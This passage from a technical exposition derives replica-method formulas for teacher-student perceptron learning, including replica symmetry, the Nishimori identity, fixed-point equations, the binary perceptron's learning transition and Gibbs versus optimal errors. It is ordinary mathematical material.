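The case $s=1$ shows what the conjugate variables do. Here $G_S=\ln(2\cosh\hat m)-m\hat m$, and setting the derivative with respect to $\hat m$ to zero gives $m=\tanh\hat m$. The conjugate variable $\hat m$ is the bias on each weight that makes the required overlap $m$ typical. For $m=0.5$, $\hat m=0.549$. A weight that takes the values ±1 with probabilities proportional to $e^{\pm0.549}$ is +1 three times out of four, as an overlap of 0.5 requires. Inserting $\hat m$ gives $G_S=0.562$, which is the binary entropy $H_2(0.5)$ from the annealed calculation.

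Strictly, the conjugates run along the imaginary axis, since they replaced $ik$. For integer $s$, we can deform the path of integration to pass through a real stationary point, using a standard technique from complex analysis.

### Keeping the largest exponent

Combining the count with the probability $P$ and using $n=\alpha d$ gives

$$\mathbb E Z^s\simeq\int dm\,d\hat m\,dq\,d\hat q\ e^{\,dS},\qquad S=G_S+\alpha\ln P .$$

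The examples now appear only through $P$, which involves only one example, and the weights only through a sum over one weight in each copy. Aubin (2020), in *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning*, stresses that this depends on the prior being a product over weights and the channel a product over examples. Without those two properties, the exponent would have no common factor $d$.

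Because of that factor, we do not need to compute the integral. If $d$ is 1,000 and $S$ is 0.01 lower at one point than at another, the lower point contributes about 22,000 times less. As $d$ grows, one stationary point of $S$ determines the integral to leading exponential order, and $\frac1d\ln\mathbb E Z^s$ tends to $S^\star$, the value of $S$ at that point. This approximation, called the saddle-point method, gives the annealed formula at $s=1$.

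For the free entropy, we need

$$\phi=\lim_{s\to0}\frac{S^\star}{s}.$$

This equation also relies on exchanging two limits. The definition of $\phi$ takes $s\to0$ at fixed $d$, and then $d\to\infty$. The saddle-point method needs the opposite order, because it holds $s$ fixed while $d$ grows. According to Loureiro, the replica method remains a heuristic because a mathematician could not justify this exchange, or the continuation from whole $s$, with some extra work, as they could the other steps.

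### Assuming that all copies are alike

For $s=3$, one could look for the stationary point on a computer, with six overlaps and six conjugates as unknowns. For $s$ near zero, that is impossible, since an overlap matrix with 0.1 rows does not exist. We need a pattern for the matrix that gives $S$ as an explicit formula in $s$. The simplest one is replica symmetry:

$$m_a=m,\quad \hat m_a=\hat m,\quad q_{ab}=q,\quad \hat q_{ab}=\hat q\qquad\text{for all }a\neq b .$$

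Physicists call such a guess an ansatz. It is natural because relabelling the copies does not change $S$. Replica symmetry is still an assumption, because a symmetric function can have its maxima at points where the variables differ. For example, $(x-y)^2-(x-y)^4$ stays the same when we exchange $x$ and $y$, but it is largest at $x-y\approx\pm0.71$.

Replica symmetry means that any two students drawn independently from the posterior almost surely have the same overlap $q$. Bordelon and colleagues illustrate this by picturing the posterior as a cloud around a mean vector, where each student equals the mean plus an independent random deviation. In high dimension, independent deviations are nearly perpendicular, so they contribute almost nothing to the overlap. The overlap is therefore the squared length of the mean divided by $d$, with fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt d$. If the posterior consisted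 of several separate clouds, two draws could come from the same cloud or from different ones, and $q$ would take more than one value. This happens for some mismatched students but not for a matched one.

### Letting the number of copies go to zero

With four numbers in place of the matrices, the first two terms of $G_S$ become

$$-s\,m\hat m-\frac{s(s-1)}{2}\,q\hat q .$$

Dividing by $s$ and letting $s$ go to zero leaves $-m\hat m+\frac12q\hat q$. The second term has changed sign because the number of pairs of copies, $s(s-1)/2$, is negative for $s$ between 0 and 1 (at $s=0.1$, it is $-0.045$). A maximum over $q$ at integer $s$ can therefore become a minimum in the limit, so physicists usually write "extremise" instead of "maximise" in the final formula.

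The sum over $w_1,\dots,w_s$ still couples the copies. Since $w_a^2=1$,

$$\hat q\sum_{a<b}w_aw_b=\frac{\hat q}{2}\Big(\sum_aw_a\Big)^2-\frac{s\hat q}{2}.$$

The obstacle is the square in the exponent. If the exponent were linear in the $w_a$, the sum would factorise into one factor per copy. A Gaussian identity, the Hubbard-Stratonovich transformation, makes it linear:

$$e^{b^2/2}=\int Dz\,e^{bz},\qquad Dz=\frac{dz}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-z^2/2}.$$

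To check it, complete the square: $bz-z^2/2$ equals $b^2/2-(z-b)^2/2$, and the Gaussian in $z-b$ integrates to one. With $b=\sqrt{\hat q}\sum_aw_a$, the sum becomes

$$e^{-s\hat q/2}\int Dz\sum_{w_1,\dots,w_s}e^{(\sqrt{\hat q}\,z+\hat m)\sum_aw_a}=e^{-s\hat q/2}\int Dz\,\big[2\cosh(\sqrt{\hat q}\,z+\hat m)\big]^s .$$

The copies no longer interact. Each responds separately to the same random number $z$. The variable $s$ is now only an exponent, so nothing prevents it from being 0.1 or 0.001. For small $s$, we expand the power as $1+s\ln(2\cosh(\cdot))$ and take the logarithm. The entropic term, the limit of $G_S/s$, is

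$$\mathcal G_S=-m\hat m-\frac{\hat q}{2}(1-q)+\int Dz\,\ln\!\big[2\cosh(\sqrt{\hat q}\,z+\hat m)\big].$$

The probability $P$ needs the same treatment. Lucibello and Malatesta apply the Gaussian identity to it after writing the weighted sums as Fourier integrals. A shorter way is to split each weighted sum into a part that all students have in common and a private part:

$$v_a=\sqrt q\,z+\sqrt{1-q}\;\xi_a,\qquad u=\frac{m}{\sqrt q}\,z+\sqrt{1-\frac{m^2}{q}}\;\zeta ,$$

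with $z$, $\zeta$ and all the $\xi_a$ independent standard Gaussian numbers. Multiplying out confirms that the variances are one, that any two students' sums have covariance $q$, and that the teacher's sum has covariance $m$ with each. Once $z$ is fixed, the students' answers are independent of one another and of the teacher's. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian number lies below $x$. Each student answers +1 with probability $\Phi\big(z\sqrt{q/(1-q)}\big)$ and the teacher with probability $\Phi\big(mz/\sqrt{q-m^2}\big)$. Agreement on −1 is as likely as agreement on +1, so

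$$P=2\int Dz\ \Phi\!\left(\frac{mz}{\sqrt{q-m^2}}\right)\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}\;z\right)^{\!s}.$$

At $m=q=1/2$, both arguments equal $z$, and the integral gives $P=2/(s+2)$. That is 2/3 for one student and 1/2 for two, matching the earlier values. At $s=0$ it is 1, and the slope of $\ln P$ there is −1/2. For general overlaps, the slope is the energetic term,

$$\mathcal G_E=2\int Dz\ \Phi\!\left(\frac{mz}{\sqrt{q-m^2}}\right)\ln\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}\;z\right),$$

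and the free entropy is

$$\phi=\operatorname*{extr}_{m,\hat m,q,\hat q}\big[\mathcal G_S+\alpha\,\mathcal G_E\big].$$

The calculation has reduced a sum over $2^d$ weight vectors, averaged over all datasets, to a search over four numbers. The formula allows several stationary points, and the derivation for small $s$ does not determine which one to take. For the matched student, Barbier and colleagues prove the formula and show which stationary point is correct.

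### What the two terms mean

The entropic term is the logarithm, per weight, of the number of students with the given overlaps. Without data ($\alpha=0$), all four numbers are zero at the extremum and $\phi=\ln2$, because every weight vector is allowed.

Inside the integral, $\sqrt{\hat q}\,z+\hat m$ is a bias that acts on one weight. The constant part $\hat m$ pulls the weight towards the teacher's value, +1. The random part $\sqrt{\hat q}\,z$ comes from the randomness of the particular dataset, and it differs from weight to weight but is the same for all students. If the total bias on a weight is 1, 88% of the students in the posterior have +1 there, and if it is −1, 88% have the wrong sign.

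The energetic term is the average logarithm of the fraction of students that survive one more example, meaning that they classify it correctly. For a new input, $z$ measures how strongly the students agree on the label. At $q=1/2$ and $z=1$, 84% of them output +1, so the surviving fraction is 84% if the teacher's label is +1 and 16% if it is −1. The $\Phi$ outside the logarithm weights these two cases by the probability that the teacher gives each label.

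With no overlap at all, half of the students survive each example and $\mathcal G_E=-\ln2$. At $m=q=1/2$, it is −0.5, so the next label supplies 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits. The prior and the channel enter in different places, so we can change one without redoing the calculation for the other. Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina (2026), in *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks*, let the student make training errors at the price of a factor $e^{-\beta}$ each. Their entropic term is the same as the one above. In the energetic term, they replace the $\Phi$ inside the logarithm with

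$$e^{-\beta}+(1-e^{-\beta})\,\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}\;z\right).$$

Every student keeps at least the weight $e^{-\beta}$, and the second part raises the weight to one for students that get the example right. The $\Phi$ outside the logarithm does not change because it describes the teacher, which still makes no errors.

### The matched student and one extra copy

Aubin organises the calculation slightly differently and treats the teacher as copy number zero. For a matched student, this is literally correct. Normalise $Z$ with the prior, so that it is the probability of the training labels given the inputs. Each possible set of labels then occurs with probability $Z$, so averaging $Z^s$ over labels means summing $Z\cdot Z^s=Z^{s+1}$. In the three-weight example with two inputs, the four label pairs have probabilities 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8, which gives

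$$\mathbb E Z^s=2\left(\tfrac38\right)^{s+1}+2\left(\tfrac18\right)^{s+1}.$$

Its slope at $s=0$ is −1.26, the same value of $\mathbb E\ln Z$ that we found directly from the label entropy.

All $s+1$ copies therefore play the same role, and for a matched student $m=q$ and $\hat m=\hat q$. Both functions $\Phi$ in the energetic term then have the same argument, and the free entropy of the binary perceptron depends on two numbers:

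$$\phi=\operatorname*{extr}_{q,\hat q}\left[-\frac{\hat q(1+q)}{2}+\int Dz\,\ln\!\big[2\cosh(\sqrt{\hat q}\,z+\hat q)\big]+2\alpha\int Dz\,\Phi(cz)\ln\Phi(cz)\right],\quad c=\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}} .$$

### The general single-layer formula

For any prior and any output channel, subject to mild technical conditions, the matched student's free entropy is

$$\phi=\sup_{0\le q\le\rho}\ \inf_{\hat q\ge0}\left\{\psi(\hat q)+\alpha\,\Psi(q)-\frac{q\hat q}{2}\right\},$$

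where $\rho$ is the average squared size of a teacher weight, which is 1 for ±1 weights and for standard Gaussian ones. Barbier and colleagues identify $\psi$ and $\Psi$ as the free entropies of two small guessing problems, each with a single unknown number.

In the problem behind $\psi$, someone draws one weight $w^*$ from the prior and shows it to us through Gaussian noise:

$$Y=\sqrt{\hat q}\;w^*+z .$$

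We know $Y$, $\hat q$ and the prior, and we want $w^*$. The probability density of $Y$ for a candidate value $w$ is proportional to $e^{-(Y-\sqrt{\hat q}\,w)^2/2}$. Expanding the square and dropping the factor that does not involve $w$, we get the normaliser of the posterior, and its average logarithm is

$$\psi(\hat q)=\mathbb E\ln\int dP_0(w)\,e^{\sqrt{\hat q}\,Yw-\hat qw^2/2}.$$

The number $\hat q$ is a signal-to-noise ratio. For a ±1 weight, the best guess is the sign of $Y$, which is wrong 16% of the time at $\hat q=1$ and 2.3% of the time at $\hat q=4$. If $w^*=+1$, then $\sqrt{\hat q}\,Y=\hat q+\sqrt{\hat q}\,z$, which is the bias inside the $\cosh$ in the binary perceptron formula, so that formula is a special case.

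In the problem behind $\Psi$, the unknown number is part of a weighted sum. The sum is $\sqrt q\,V+\sqrt{\rho-q}\;\xi^*$, where $V$ and $\xi^*$ are standard Gaussian numbers. We know $V$ but not $\xi^*$, and we see the label $y$ that the channel produces from the sum. The free entropy is the average log-probability of that label:

$$\Psi(q)=\mathbb E\ln\int D\xi\ P_{\rm out}\!\left(y\,\Big|\,\sqrt q\,V+\sqrt{\rho-q}\;\xi\right).$$

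At $q=0$ we know nothing about the sum in advance, while at $q=\rho$ we know it exactly and only the channel's noise leaves the label uncertain. For the sign channel, the inner integral is $\Phi\big(yV\sqrt{q/(1-q)}\big)$, as in the energetic term above.

The two optimisations follow the same pattern as the annealed calculation. There, minimising $\ln(2\cosh\hat m)-m\hat m$ over the bias gave the count of vectors with overlap $m$, and the overlap with the largest total exponent won. In the general formula, the minimum over $\hat q$ again accounts for the cost of an overlap $q$, and the maximum over $q$ picks the overlap that dominates. For a standard Gaussian prior, $\psi(\hat q)=\frac12[\hat q-\ln(1+\hat q)]$, and the minimum is at $\hat q=q/(1-q)$. The formula for the spherical perceptron then has a single variable:

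$$\phi=\sup_{0\le q<1}\left\{\frac12\ln(1-q)+\frac q2+2\alpha\int Dz\,\Phi(cz)\ln\Phi(cz)\right\},\qquad c=\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}} .$$

The calculation has more variables when the student has the wrong prior or channel. Loureiro and Aubin both arrive at six: the overlap with the teacher, the overlap of two students, the squared length of a student, and a conjugate for each. The teacher's squared length adds no variable, because Loureiro shows that the case $s=0$ fixes it. Since $Z^0=1$, the exponent $S$ must vanish at $s=0$, which forces the conjugate of the teacher's squared length to be zero, so the squared length keeps the value $\rho$ given by the prior.

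### Why two one-dimensional problems are enough

The $d$ weights are not independent of each other once we have seen the data. Guessing one weight at a time still describes them all, because each weight has a tiny influence on each label and there are very many labels.

Weight $i$ contributes $w_ix_i^\mu/\sqrt d$ to the weighted sum of example $\mu$, an amount of order $1/\sqrt d$, so a single label carries almost no information about the weight. It changes the log-probability of that label by a small term proportional to $w_i$, whose sign varies from example to example, and a much smaller term proportional to $w_i^2$. The sum of these terms over all $\alpha d$ examples is finite. By the central limit theorem, the linear terms add up to a Gaussian number, while the sum of the quadratic terms hardly fluctuates. The total has the form $\sqrt{\hat q}\,Yw_i-\hat qw_i^2/2$, which is the exponent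 in $\psi$. All the data together therefore give the student as much information about one weight as a single noisy observation of it with signal-to-noise ratio $\hat q$.

For a new example, the teacher's weighted sum has a part the student knows and a part it doesn't. The known part comes from the posterior average of each weight and has variance $q$ over random inputs. The unknown part comes from the deviations of the teacher's weights from these averages and has variance $\rho-q$. Both parts are sums of many small terms and hence Gaussian, so the student faces the guessing problem that defines $\Psi$.

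Barbier and colleagues call this the decoupling property. The two problems remain linked through their strengths. A larger $q$ makes the labels more informative about individual weights, which raises $\hat q$, and a larger $\hat q$ lets the student estimate the weights better, which raises $q$. The two values are consistent with each other at the extremum.

The term $-q\hat q/2$ is easier to interpret after a change to information. Barbier and colleagues show that the information per weight that the labels carry about the teacher is

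$$\inf_{q}\ \sup_{\hat q}\left\{I_{\rm weight}(\hat q)+\alpha\,I_{\rm label}(q)-\frac{\hat q}{2}(\rho-q)\right\}.$$

$I_{\rm weight}$ is the information that $Y$ carries about one weight, and $I_{\rm label}$ is the information that a label carries about the unknown part of its weighted sum. Both terms count the same evidence, so the last term corrects for the double counting.

We can check the formula on linear regression, where the answer can be computed without replicas. Take standard Gaussian weights, noise variance $\Delta=1$ and one example per weight. The extremum is at $q=0.382$ and $\hat q=0.618$. Both information terms equal 0.241 nats and the correction is 0.191, so the formula gives 0.290 nats per weight. The direct calculation involves only Gaussian integrals. It shows that the information per weight is half the average of $\ln(1+\lambda)$ over the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of the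 matrix $XX^{\top}/d$, where the rows of $X$ are the inputs. The eigenvalue distribution of such large random matrices has an exact formula, which gives an average of 0.580. Half of this is 0.290, which matches the replica result.

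## From the free entropy to overlaps and errors

The replica formula for a matched student contains two unknowns, the overlap $q$ and its conjugate $\hat q$, whose values determine the student's error. Here $q$ stands for both the overlap between two students and the overlap between a student and the teacher. An exact identity, which can be proved without replicas, justifies using the same symbol for both.

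### The teacher as one more student

There are two ways to generate a teacher together with its dataset. The obvious way is to draw the teacher from the prior, draw the inputs, and let the teacher label them. The other way is to draw the inputs, pick a set of labels with probability $Z$ (the probability of those labels given the inputs), and only then draw a teacher from the posterior. By Bayes' rule,

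$$P_0(w^*)\,P(\text{labels}\mid w^*,\text{inputs})=Z\;P(w^*\mid\text{data}).$$

The left side is the probability of a given teacher and set of labels under the first procedure, and the right side is the same probability under the second. The two procedures are therefore statistically identical. In the second one, the teacher is a random draw from the posterior, exactly like a Gibbs student. If $w^1$ and $w^2$ are two independent Gibbs students, then for any function $f$

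$$\mathbb E\,f(w^*,w^1)=\mathbb E\,f(w^2,w^1).$$

Physicists call this the Nishimori identity, after Hidetoshi Nishimori. It holds for any number of weights.

We can check the identity on the three-weight perceptron. Suppose the teacher labels both training inputs +1. The vectors $(+1,+1,+1)$, $(+1,+1,-1)$ and $(+1,-1,+1)$ fit these labels, and each is the teacher with probability 1/3. If the teacher is the first vector, a Gibbs student has an average overlap of 5/9 with it. If the teacher is either of the other two, the average is 1/3. Averaged over the three teachers, the overlap is 11/27, or about 0.41. Two independent Gibbs students also have an average overlap of 11/27. The identity holds on average over teachers but can fail for a particular teacher.

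Taking $f$ to be any function of the overlap shows that $m$ and $q$ have the same distribution, and so the same average. As Benatti and colleagues point out, the identity does not show that this distribution is narrow. Barbier and colleagues add a tiny amount of extra information about the teacher, which leaves the limiting free entropy unchanged, and prove that the overlap then converges to a single value as $d$ grows. Combined with the identity, this gives $m=q$.

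Since $q$ is the squared length of the posterior mean divided by $d$, the identity also implies that the average of $m$ cannot be negative. If $f$ records whether two networks disagree on a new input, the identity implies that two Gibbs students disagree with each other as often as one disagrees with the teacher's noiseless sign. A researcher could therefore estimate the Gibbs student's error from unlabelled inputs if the prior and channel are correct.

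When the student's model does not match the teacher's, the argument fails because the teacher no longer follows the student's posterior. The storage problem is an extreme case. Lucibello and Malatesta note that its random labels give $m=0$, while two students that fit the same labels still have $q>0$.

### The fixed-point equations

For each pair $(q,\hat q)$, the general single-layer formula assigns the value

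$$F(q,\hat q)=\psi(\hat q)+\alpha\Psi(q)-\frac{q\hat q}{2}.$$

At an extremum both partial derivatives vanish, so

$$q=2\psi'(\hat q),\qquad \hat q=2\alpha\Psi'(q).$$

The first equation describes how well we can estimate a weight observed through Gaussian noise with signal-to-noise ratio $\hat q$, where $2\psi'(\hat q)$ is the average square of our best estimate. The second equation gives the signal-to-noise ratio that $\alpha d$ labels provide when the student already has overlap $q$. We can solve the pair numerically by guessing $q$, computing $\hat q$ from it, computing a new $q$ from $\hat q$, and repeating until the values stop changing.

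The equations can have several solutions, and repeated substitution finds only one. Barbier and colleagues prove that the limiting free entropy is the largest value of $F$ over all the solutions. For almost every $\alpha$, a single $q$ attains this value, and that $q$ is the overlap of a typical Gibbs student with the teacher.

The other local maxima are metastable, like water that stays liquid below its freezing point. A search that starts near one of them may stay there for a long time, even though the posterior probability of that region shrinks exponentially with $d$.

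### A linear teacher, worked by hand

For linear regression with standard Gaussian weights, we can solve everything on paper. The label is $y=z+\text{noise}$, with noise variance $\Delta$. With the $\psi$ of the Gaussian prior, given earlier, the first equation becomes

$$q=\frac{\hat q}{1+\hat q}.$$

For the second, recall that the student knows a part of each weighted sum and that the unknown part has variance $1-q$. Given the known part, the label is Gaussian with variance $\Delta+1-q$. The average logarithm of its density is $\Psi(q)=-\frac12\ln[2\pi e(\Delta+1-q)]$, and differentiating gives

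$$\hat q=\frac{\alpha}{\Delta+1-q}.$$

Each label thus gives a measurement of a weight, corrupted by the label noise and by the student's uncertainty about all the other weights. This uncertainty shrinks as the student learns.

Let $E=1-q$. This is the mean squared error of the student's estimate of a weight, and also the mean squared error with which it predicts the teacher's noiseless output on a new input. The first equation gives $E=1/(1+\hat q)$. Inserting $\hat q=\alpha/(\Delta+E)$ and clearing the fraction leaves

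$$E^2+(\Delta+\alpha-1)E-\Delta=0 .$$

The product of the two roots is $-\Delta$, so exactly one root is positive and there is no competing solution. The error falls smoothly as examples accumulate. With $\Delta=0.5$, it is 0.707 at half an example per weight, 0.5 at one and 0.281 at two. Repeated substitution also converges to this solution. At $\alpha=1$, starting from $q=0$, it gives 0.4, 0.476 and 0.494, approaching 0.5.

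The equation agrees with elementary results in two limits. Without noise, it gives $E=1-\alpha$ up to $\alpha=1$, where $d$ linear equations determine the $d$ unknowns, and $E=0$ beyond that. For large $\alpha$, it gives $E\approx\Delta/\alpha$, the usual rate at which averaging reduces noise.

The free entropy also agrees with the random-matrix formula at $\Delta=0.5$, as it did at $\Delta=1$. For $\alpha=1$ and $\Delta=0.5$, the solution is $q=0.5$ and $\hat q=1$. The weight term and the label term each contribute $\frac12\ln2=0.347$ nats. Subtracting the correction for double counting, $\frac{\hat q}{2}(1-q)=0.25$, gives 0.443 nats of information per weight about the teacher. The random-matrix formula now averages $\ln(1+\lambda/\Delta)$ instead of $\ln(1+\lambda)$. The average is $2\ln2-\frac12=0.886$, and half of it is 0.443.

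### Why the binary perceptron jumps

For ±1 weights and noiseless sign labels, differentiating the free entropy gives

$$q=\int Dz\,\tanh\!\big(\sqrt{\hat q}\,z+\hat q\big),\qquad
\hat q=\frac{\alpha}{\pi\sqrt{1-q^2}}\int \frac{Dz}{\Phi\big(z\sqrt{q/(1+q)}\big)} .$$

In the first equation, the hyperbolic tangent is the average of one weight over the students when the data bias it by the amount in brackets. The second integral equals 2 at $q=0$, so $\hat q$ starts at $2\alpha/\pi$. Even a student with no overlap with the teacher therefore gains some information from each label, and learning begins with the first examples.

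At one example per weight, the solution is $q\approx0.56$, and a Gibbs student mislabels 31% of new inputs. The free entropy, including the $\ln2$ term, is about 0.106 per weight, so with 1,000 weights about $10^{46}$ weight vectors fit the data, including the teacher.

The value $q=1$ is also a solution, with $\hat q=\infty$ and free entropy zero. It stands for the teacher alone. To see how the two solutions compete, we can minimise $F$ over $\hat q$ at each fixed $q$, which leaves a curve over the overlap:

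$$F(q)=S(q)-\alpha L(q).$$

The entropic part $S(q)$ falls from $\ln 2$ at $q=0$, where every weight vector is allowed, to zero at $q=1$, where only one is left. $L(q)$, the uncertainty in nats about the next label for a student with overlap $q$, also falls from $\ln 2$ to zero. The number of examples enters only through the factor $\alpha$. The table lists the two parts and the resulting height of the curve.

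| Overlap $q$ | $S(q)$ | $L(q)$ | $F$ at $\alpha=1$ | $F$ at $\alpha=1.245$ | $F$ at $\alpha=1.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | −0.170 | −0.277 |
| 0.550 | 0.581 | 0.475 | 0.106 | −0.010 | −0.084 |
| 0.694 | 0.490 | 0.394 | 0.096 | 0.000 | −0.061 |
| 0.931 | 0.198 | 0.188 | 0.009 | −0.037 | −0.066 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $\alpha=1$, the curve peaks near $q=0.56$, where it is well above its value at $q=1$. More examples lower the curve everywhere except at $q=1$, where no label is uncertain. At $\alpha\approx1.245$, the peak is at $q\approx0.694$ and its height has fallen to zero. Beyond that, the curve is highest at $q=1$, so the predicted overlap jumps from 0.694 to 1 and the Gibbs error falls from about 0.26 to zero. This is a first-order transition. The free entropy is continuous, but its slope changes abruptly because the average uncertainty about the next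 label drops from 0.394 nats (0.57 bits) to zero.

A negative free entropy at the lower peak cannot be a correct prediction, because it would mean that fewer than one weight vector fits the examples, and the teacher always fits them. The peak still matters for algorithms, and it remains on the curve up to about 1.49 examples per weight, where it merges with the dip to its right. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* described such a coexistence of perfect generalisation with a metastable state in 1990. *Teacher-student learning for a binary perceptron with quantum fluctuations* (2021) reports the same exchange at 1.245 examples per weight, from a numerical solution of the equations for students that can make rare training errors ($\beta=20$).

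The dip explains why the overlap does not simply climb to 1. Close to $q=1$, the uncertainty $L(q)$ is about $0.72\sqrt{1-q}$, while $S(q)$ shrinks almost in proportion to $1-q$. $L(q)$ is therefore much larger than $S(q)$ there, so the curve always dips below zero just before $q=1$. With spherical weights, $S(q)$ is instead $\frac12\ln(1-q)+\frac q2$, which goes to minus infinity at $q=1$ because an exact match has no volume in a continuous set of students. Some students are always slightly off, so the spherical perceptron improves smoothly and never reaches zero error at finite $\alpha$.

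According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), typical solutions of the binary perceptron are isolated at every $\alpha$, and the teacher is just as isolated and differs from them only in its generalisation error. At the transition, where the wrong solutions disappear, a typical one still differs from the teacher in 15% of its signs.

The equations above give a threshold of 1.245, one of two published values; Barbier and colleagues give 1.249. Their proof concerns the overlap in the limit of large $d$, so a student beyond the threshold could still have the wrong sign on some weights, as long as the number of these weights grows more slowly than $d$. The counting bound of Lyuu and Rivin rules out these remaining errors above 1.448 examples per weight.

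### One student or the vote of all

The overlap $q$ determines the errors of both the Gibbs student and the matched student. A Gibbs student has overlap $q$ with the teacher, so the arccosine formula gives

$$\varepsilon_{\rm Gibbs}=\frac{\arccos q}{\pi}.$$

The matched student's vote is equivalent to a single sign perceptron whose weights are the posterior average. This average vector has squared length $qd$, and by the Nishimori identity its scalar product with the teacher is also $qd$. The teacher has length $\sqrt d$, so the cosine of the angle between them is $qd/(\sqrt{qd}\,\sqrt d)=\sqrt q$, and

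$$\varepsilon_{\rm opt}=\frac{\arccos\sqrt q}{\pi}.$$

At $q=0.9$, the Gibbs student errs on 14.4% of new inputs and the matched student on 10.2%. At $q=0.5$, the Gibbs student errs on one in three and the matched student on one in four. Averaging helps because the students deviate from the mean in different directions, and these deviations cancel.

For binary weights, the average vector is not itself a binary perceptron, but rounding each weight to +1 or −1 makes it one. A fraction $\Phi(-\sqrt{\hat q})$ of the rounded weights have the wrong sign. Just below the transition, $\hat q\approx1.57$, so 10.5% of the weights are wrong and the rounded network errs on 21% of inputs. The vote errs on 18.7%, and a Gibbs student errs on 26%, although it fits every training example.

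When $q$ is close to 1, $\arccos q\approx\sqrt{2(1-q)}$ and $\arccos\sqrt q\approx\sqrt{1-q}$, so a single student errs about $\sqrt2$ times as often as the vote. *Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm* (1991) also derives a factor approaching $\sqrt2$ for a perceptron that learns from noisy examples, under certain assumptions.

For spherical weights, we can also find how fast the errors decay. Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, expand the fixed-point equations near $q=1$ and obtain

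$$\hat q\approx\frac{k\alpha}{\sqrt{1-q}},\qquad k\approx0.7206 .$$

The square root combines two effects. A student near the teacher is uncertain only about inputs close to the boundary, and the fraction of such inputs shrinks as $\sqrt{1-q}$. But each one constrains the boundary more precisely, which contributes a factor $1/(1-q)$. Since $1-q\approx1/\hat q$ for Gaussian weights, we have $\sqrt{1-q}\approx1/(k\alpha)$. The matched student's error is then $1/(\pi k\alpha)\approx0.442/\alpha$, and the Gibbs error is $\sqrt2$ times larger, about $0.625/\alpha$. At ten examples per weight, the errors are roughly 4.4% and 6.2%.

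Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon (1997), in *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*, give the same two constants. They also give an error of $0.5005/\alpha$ for the maximum-margin student, which keeps the largest possible distance between its boundary and the nearest training input. For large $\alpha$, this error is about 13% above the optimum, so one well-chosen weight vector recovers most of the benefit of the vote.

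Buhot and colleagues then tested the prediction for the optimal student. They designed a training loss whose minimum is the optimal weight vector, ran gradient descent on it for networks of several sizes, and extrapolated the errors to infinite size. The extrapolated errors agreed with the theory. Small networks made slightly fewer errors than in the infinite-size limit, and the spread between training sets vanished as the networks grew.

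Buhot and colleagues also find that some training inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary of the optimal student, which is the average of all fitting students, whereas the maximum-margin student keeps every input at least about $1.004/\alpha$ away. They conclude that the average lies near the edge of the version space, not in the middle as one might expect, that the version space must be far from spherical, and that the teacher lies even closer to the edge.

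### How the output function moves the transition

The entropic part depends only on the prior, so changing the output channel alters only the energetic part. Barbier and colleagues study the symmetric door, $y=\operatorname{sign}(|z|-K)$, which outputs −1 when the weighted sum lies within $K$ of zero and +1 otherwise. With $K\approx0.6745$, both labels are equally likely. Reversing every weight leaves all the labels unchanged, so $q=0$ always solves the fixed-point equations. For binary weights, the free entropy at this solution is $(1-\alpha)\ln2$, because the student can predict each new label no better than chance, so each label removes half of the remaining weight vectors.

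This line reaches zero at $\alpha=1$, where the matched student jumps from random guessing to perfect prediction. No smaller $\alpha$ could suffice for binary weights, because each ±1 label provides at most one bit. The ordinary sign perceptron needs $\alpha\approx1.245$ because its students learn early and can partly predict the later labels. Since the door treats $w$ and $-w$ alike, the data determine the teacher only up to an overall sign.

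With continuous, Gaussian weights, the door still has a threshold below which the student learns nothing, but no finite $\alpha$ gives perfect prediction. Aubin and colleagues find that the optimal error stays at one half until about 1.39 examples per weight and then decreases towards zero as $\alpha$ grows.

Real-valued labels can carry much more than one bit, and their thresholds can be far lower. Barbier and colleagues consider a teacher in which only some weights are non-zero, with Gaussian values. If 30% are non-zero, recovery from noiseless linear labels $y=z$ is possible above 0.3 examples per weight. The threshold is the same for $y=|z|$, which loses the sign. It doubles to 0.6 for $y=\max(0,z)$, because about half of the labels are zero and indicate only that $z$ was negative.

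A periodic output can produce a jump even with continuous weights. In the quantum-circuit perceptron of Benatti and colleagues, the label is the sign of $\sin(\lambda z)$, so it flips each time the weighted sum moves by $\pi/\lambda$. The weights lie on a sphere, and combining the two fixed-point equations gives the number of examples at which a given overlap is stationary:

$$\alpha(q)=\frac{q}{2(1-q)\,\Psi'(q)} .$$

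A stationary point is a local maximum of the free-entropy curve where this function rises with $q$, and a local minimum where it falls. For the ordinary sign perceptron, the function rises throughout, so there is one solution for each $\alpha$. For $\lambda$ above about 1.944, it rises, falls and rises again. The free-entropy curve then has two local maxima over a range of $\alpha$, and the predicted overlap jumps where their heights are equal. For $\lambda=2.2$, the jump occurs at 2.36 examples per weight. The jump at 3.21 described earlier is for $\lambda=3$, where the overlap goes from 0.006 to 0.968. Beyond this point, the weakly aligned solution gives an incorrect error prediction, close to one half.

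The number of examples per weight at the transition grows slowly with the frequency $\lambda$, roughly as $\log_2\lambda$ plus a smaller correction. To predict labels, the student must locate the teacher's weighted sum to within one stripe. This takes about $\ln\lambda$ nats per weight, and each label provides at most $\ln 2$. At high frequency, doubling the number of stripes therefore requires about one more example per weight. These values come from a replica calculation with ±1 inputs and a discontinuous output, a case that Benatti and colleagues do not prove.

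After the jump, the Gibbs error at large $\alpha$ is $0.625/\alpha$ for every frequency $\lambda$, the same as for the ordinary spherical perceptron. More stripes make each label more informative about the teacher's direction, but they also make the student's predictions more sensitive to remaining misalignment, and the two effects cancel.

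## What algorithms reach compared with the predicted limit

The matched student's vote weighs every weight vector, which no training run can do. For single-layer teachers, we can calculate how close one fast algorithm, approximate message passing (AMP), comes to the optimal error, because both errors follow from the same free-entropy curve.

### One iteration of approximate message passing

AMP replaces the posterior with one estimate per weight. For a ±1 weight, this is an average $a_i$ between −1 and 1, and a value of 0.9 means the algorithm gives +1 a 95% probability. AMP also stores one number $g^\mu$ per training example, which measures how strongly the example's label pushes the prediction for that example up or down. For other priors, AMP also needs a variance for each weight, but for ±1 weights the variance is $1-a_i^2$.

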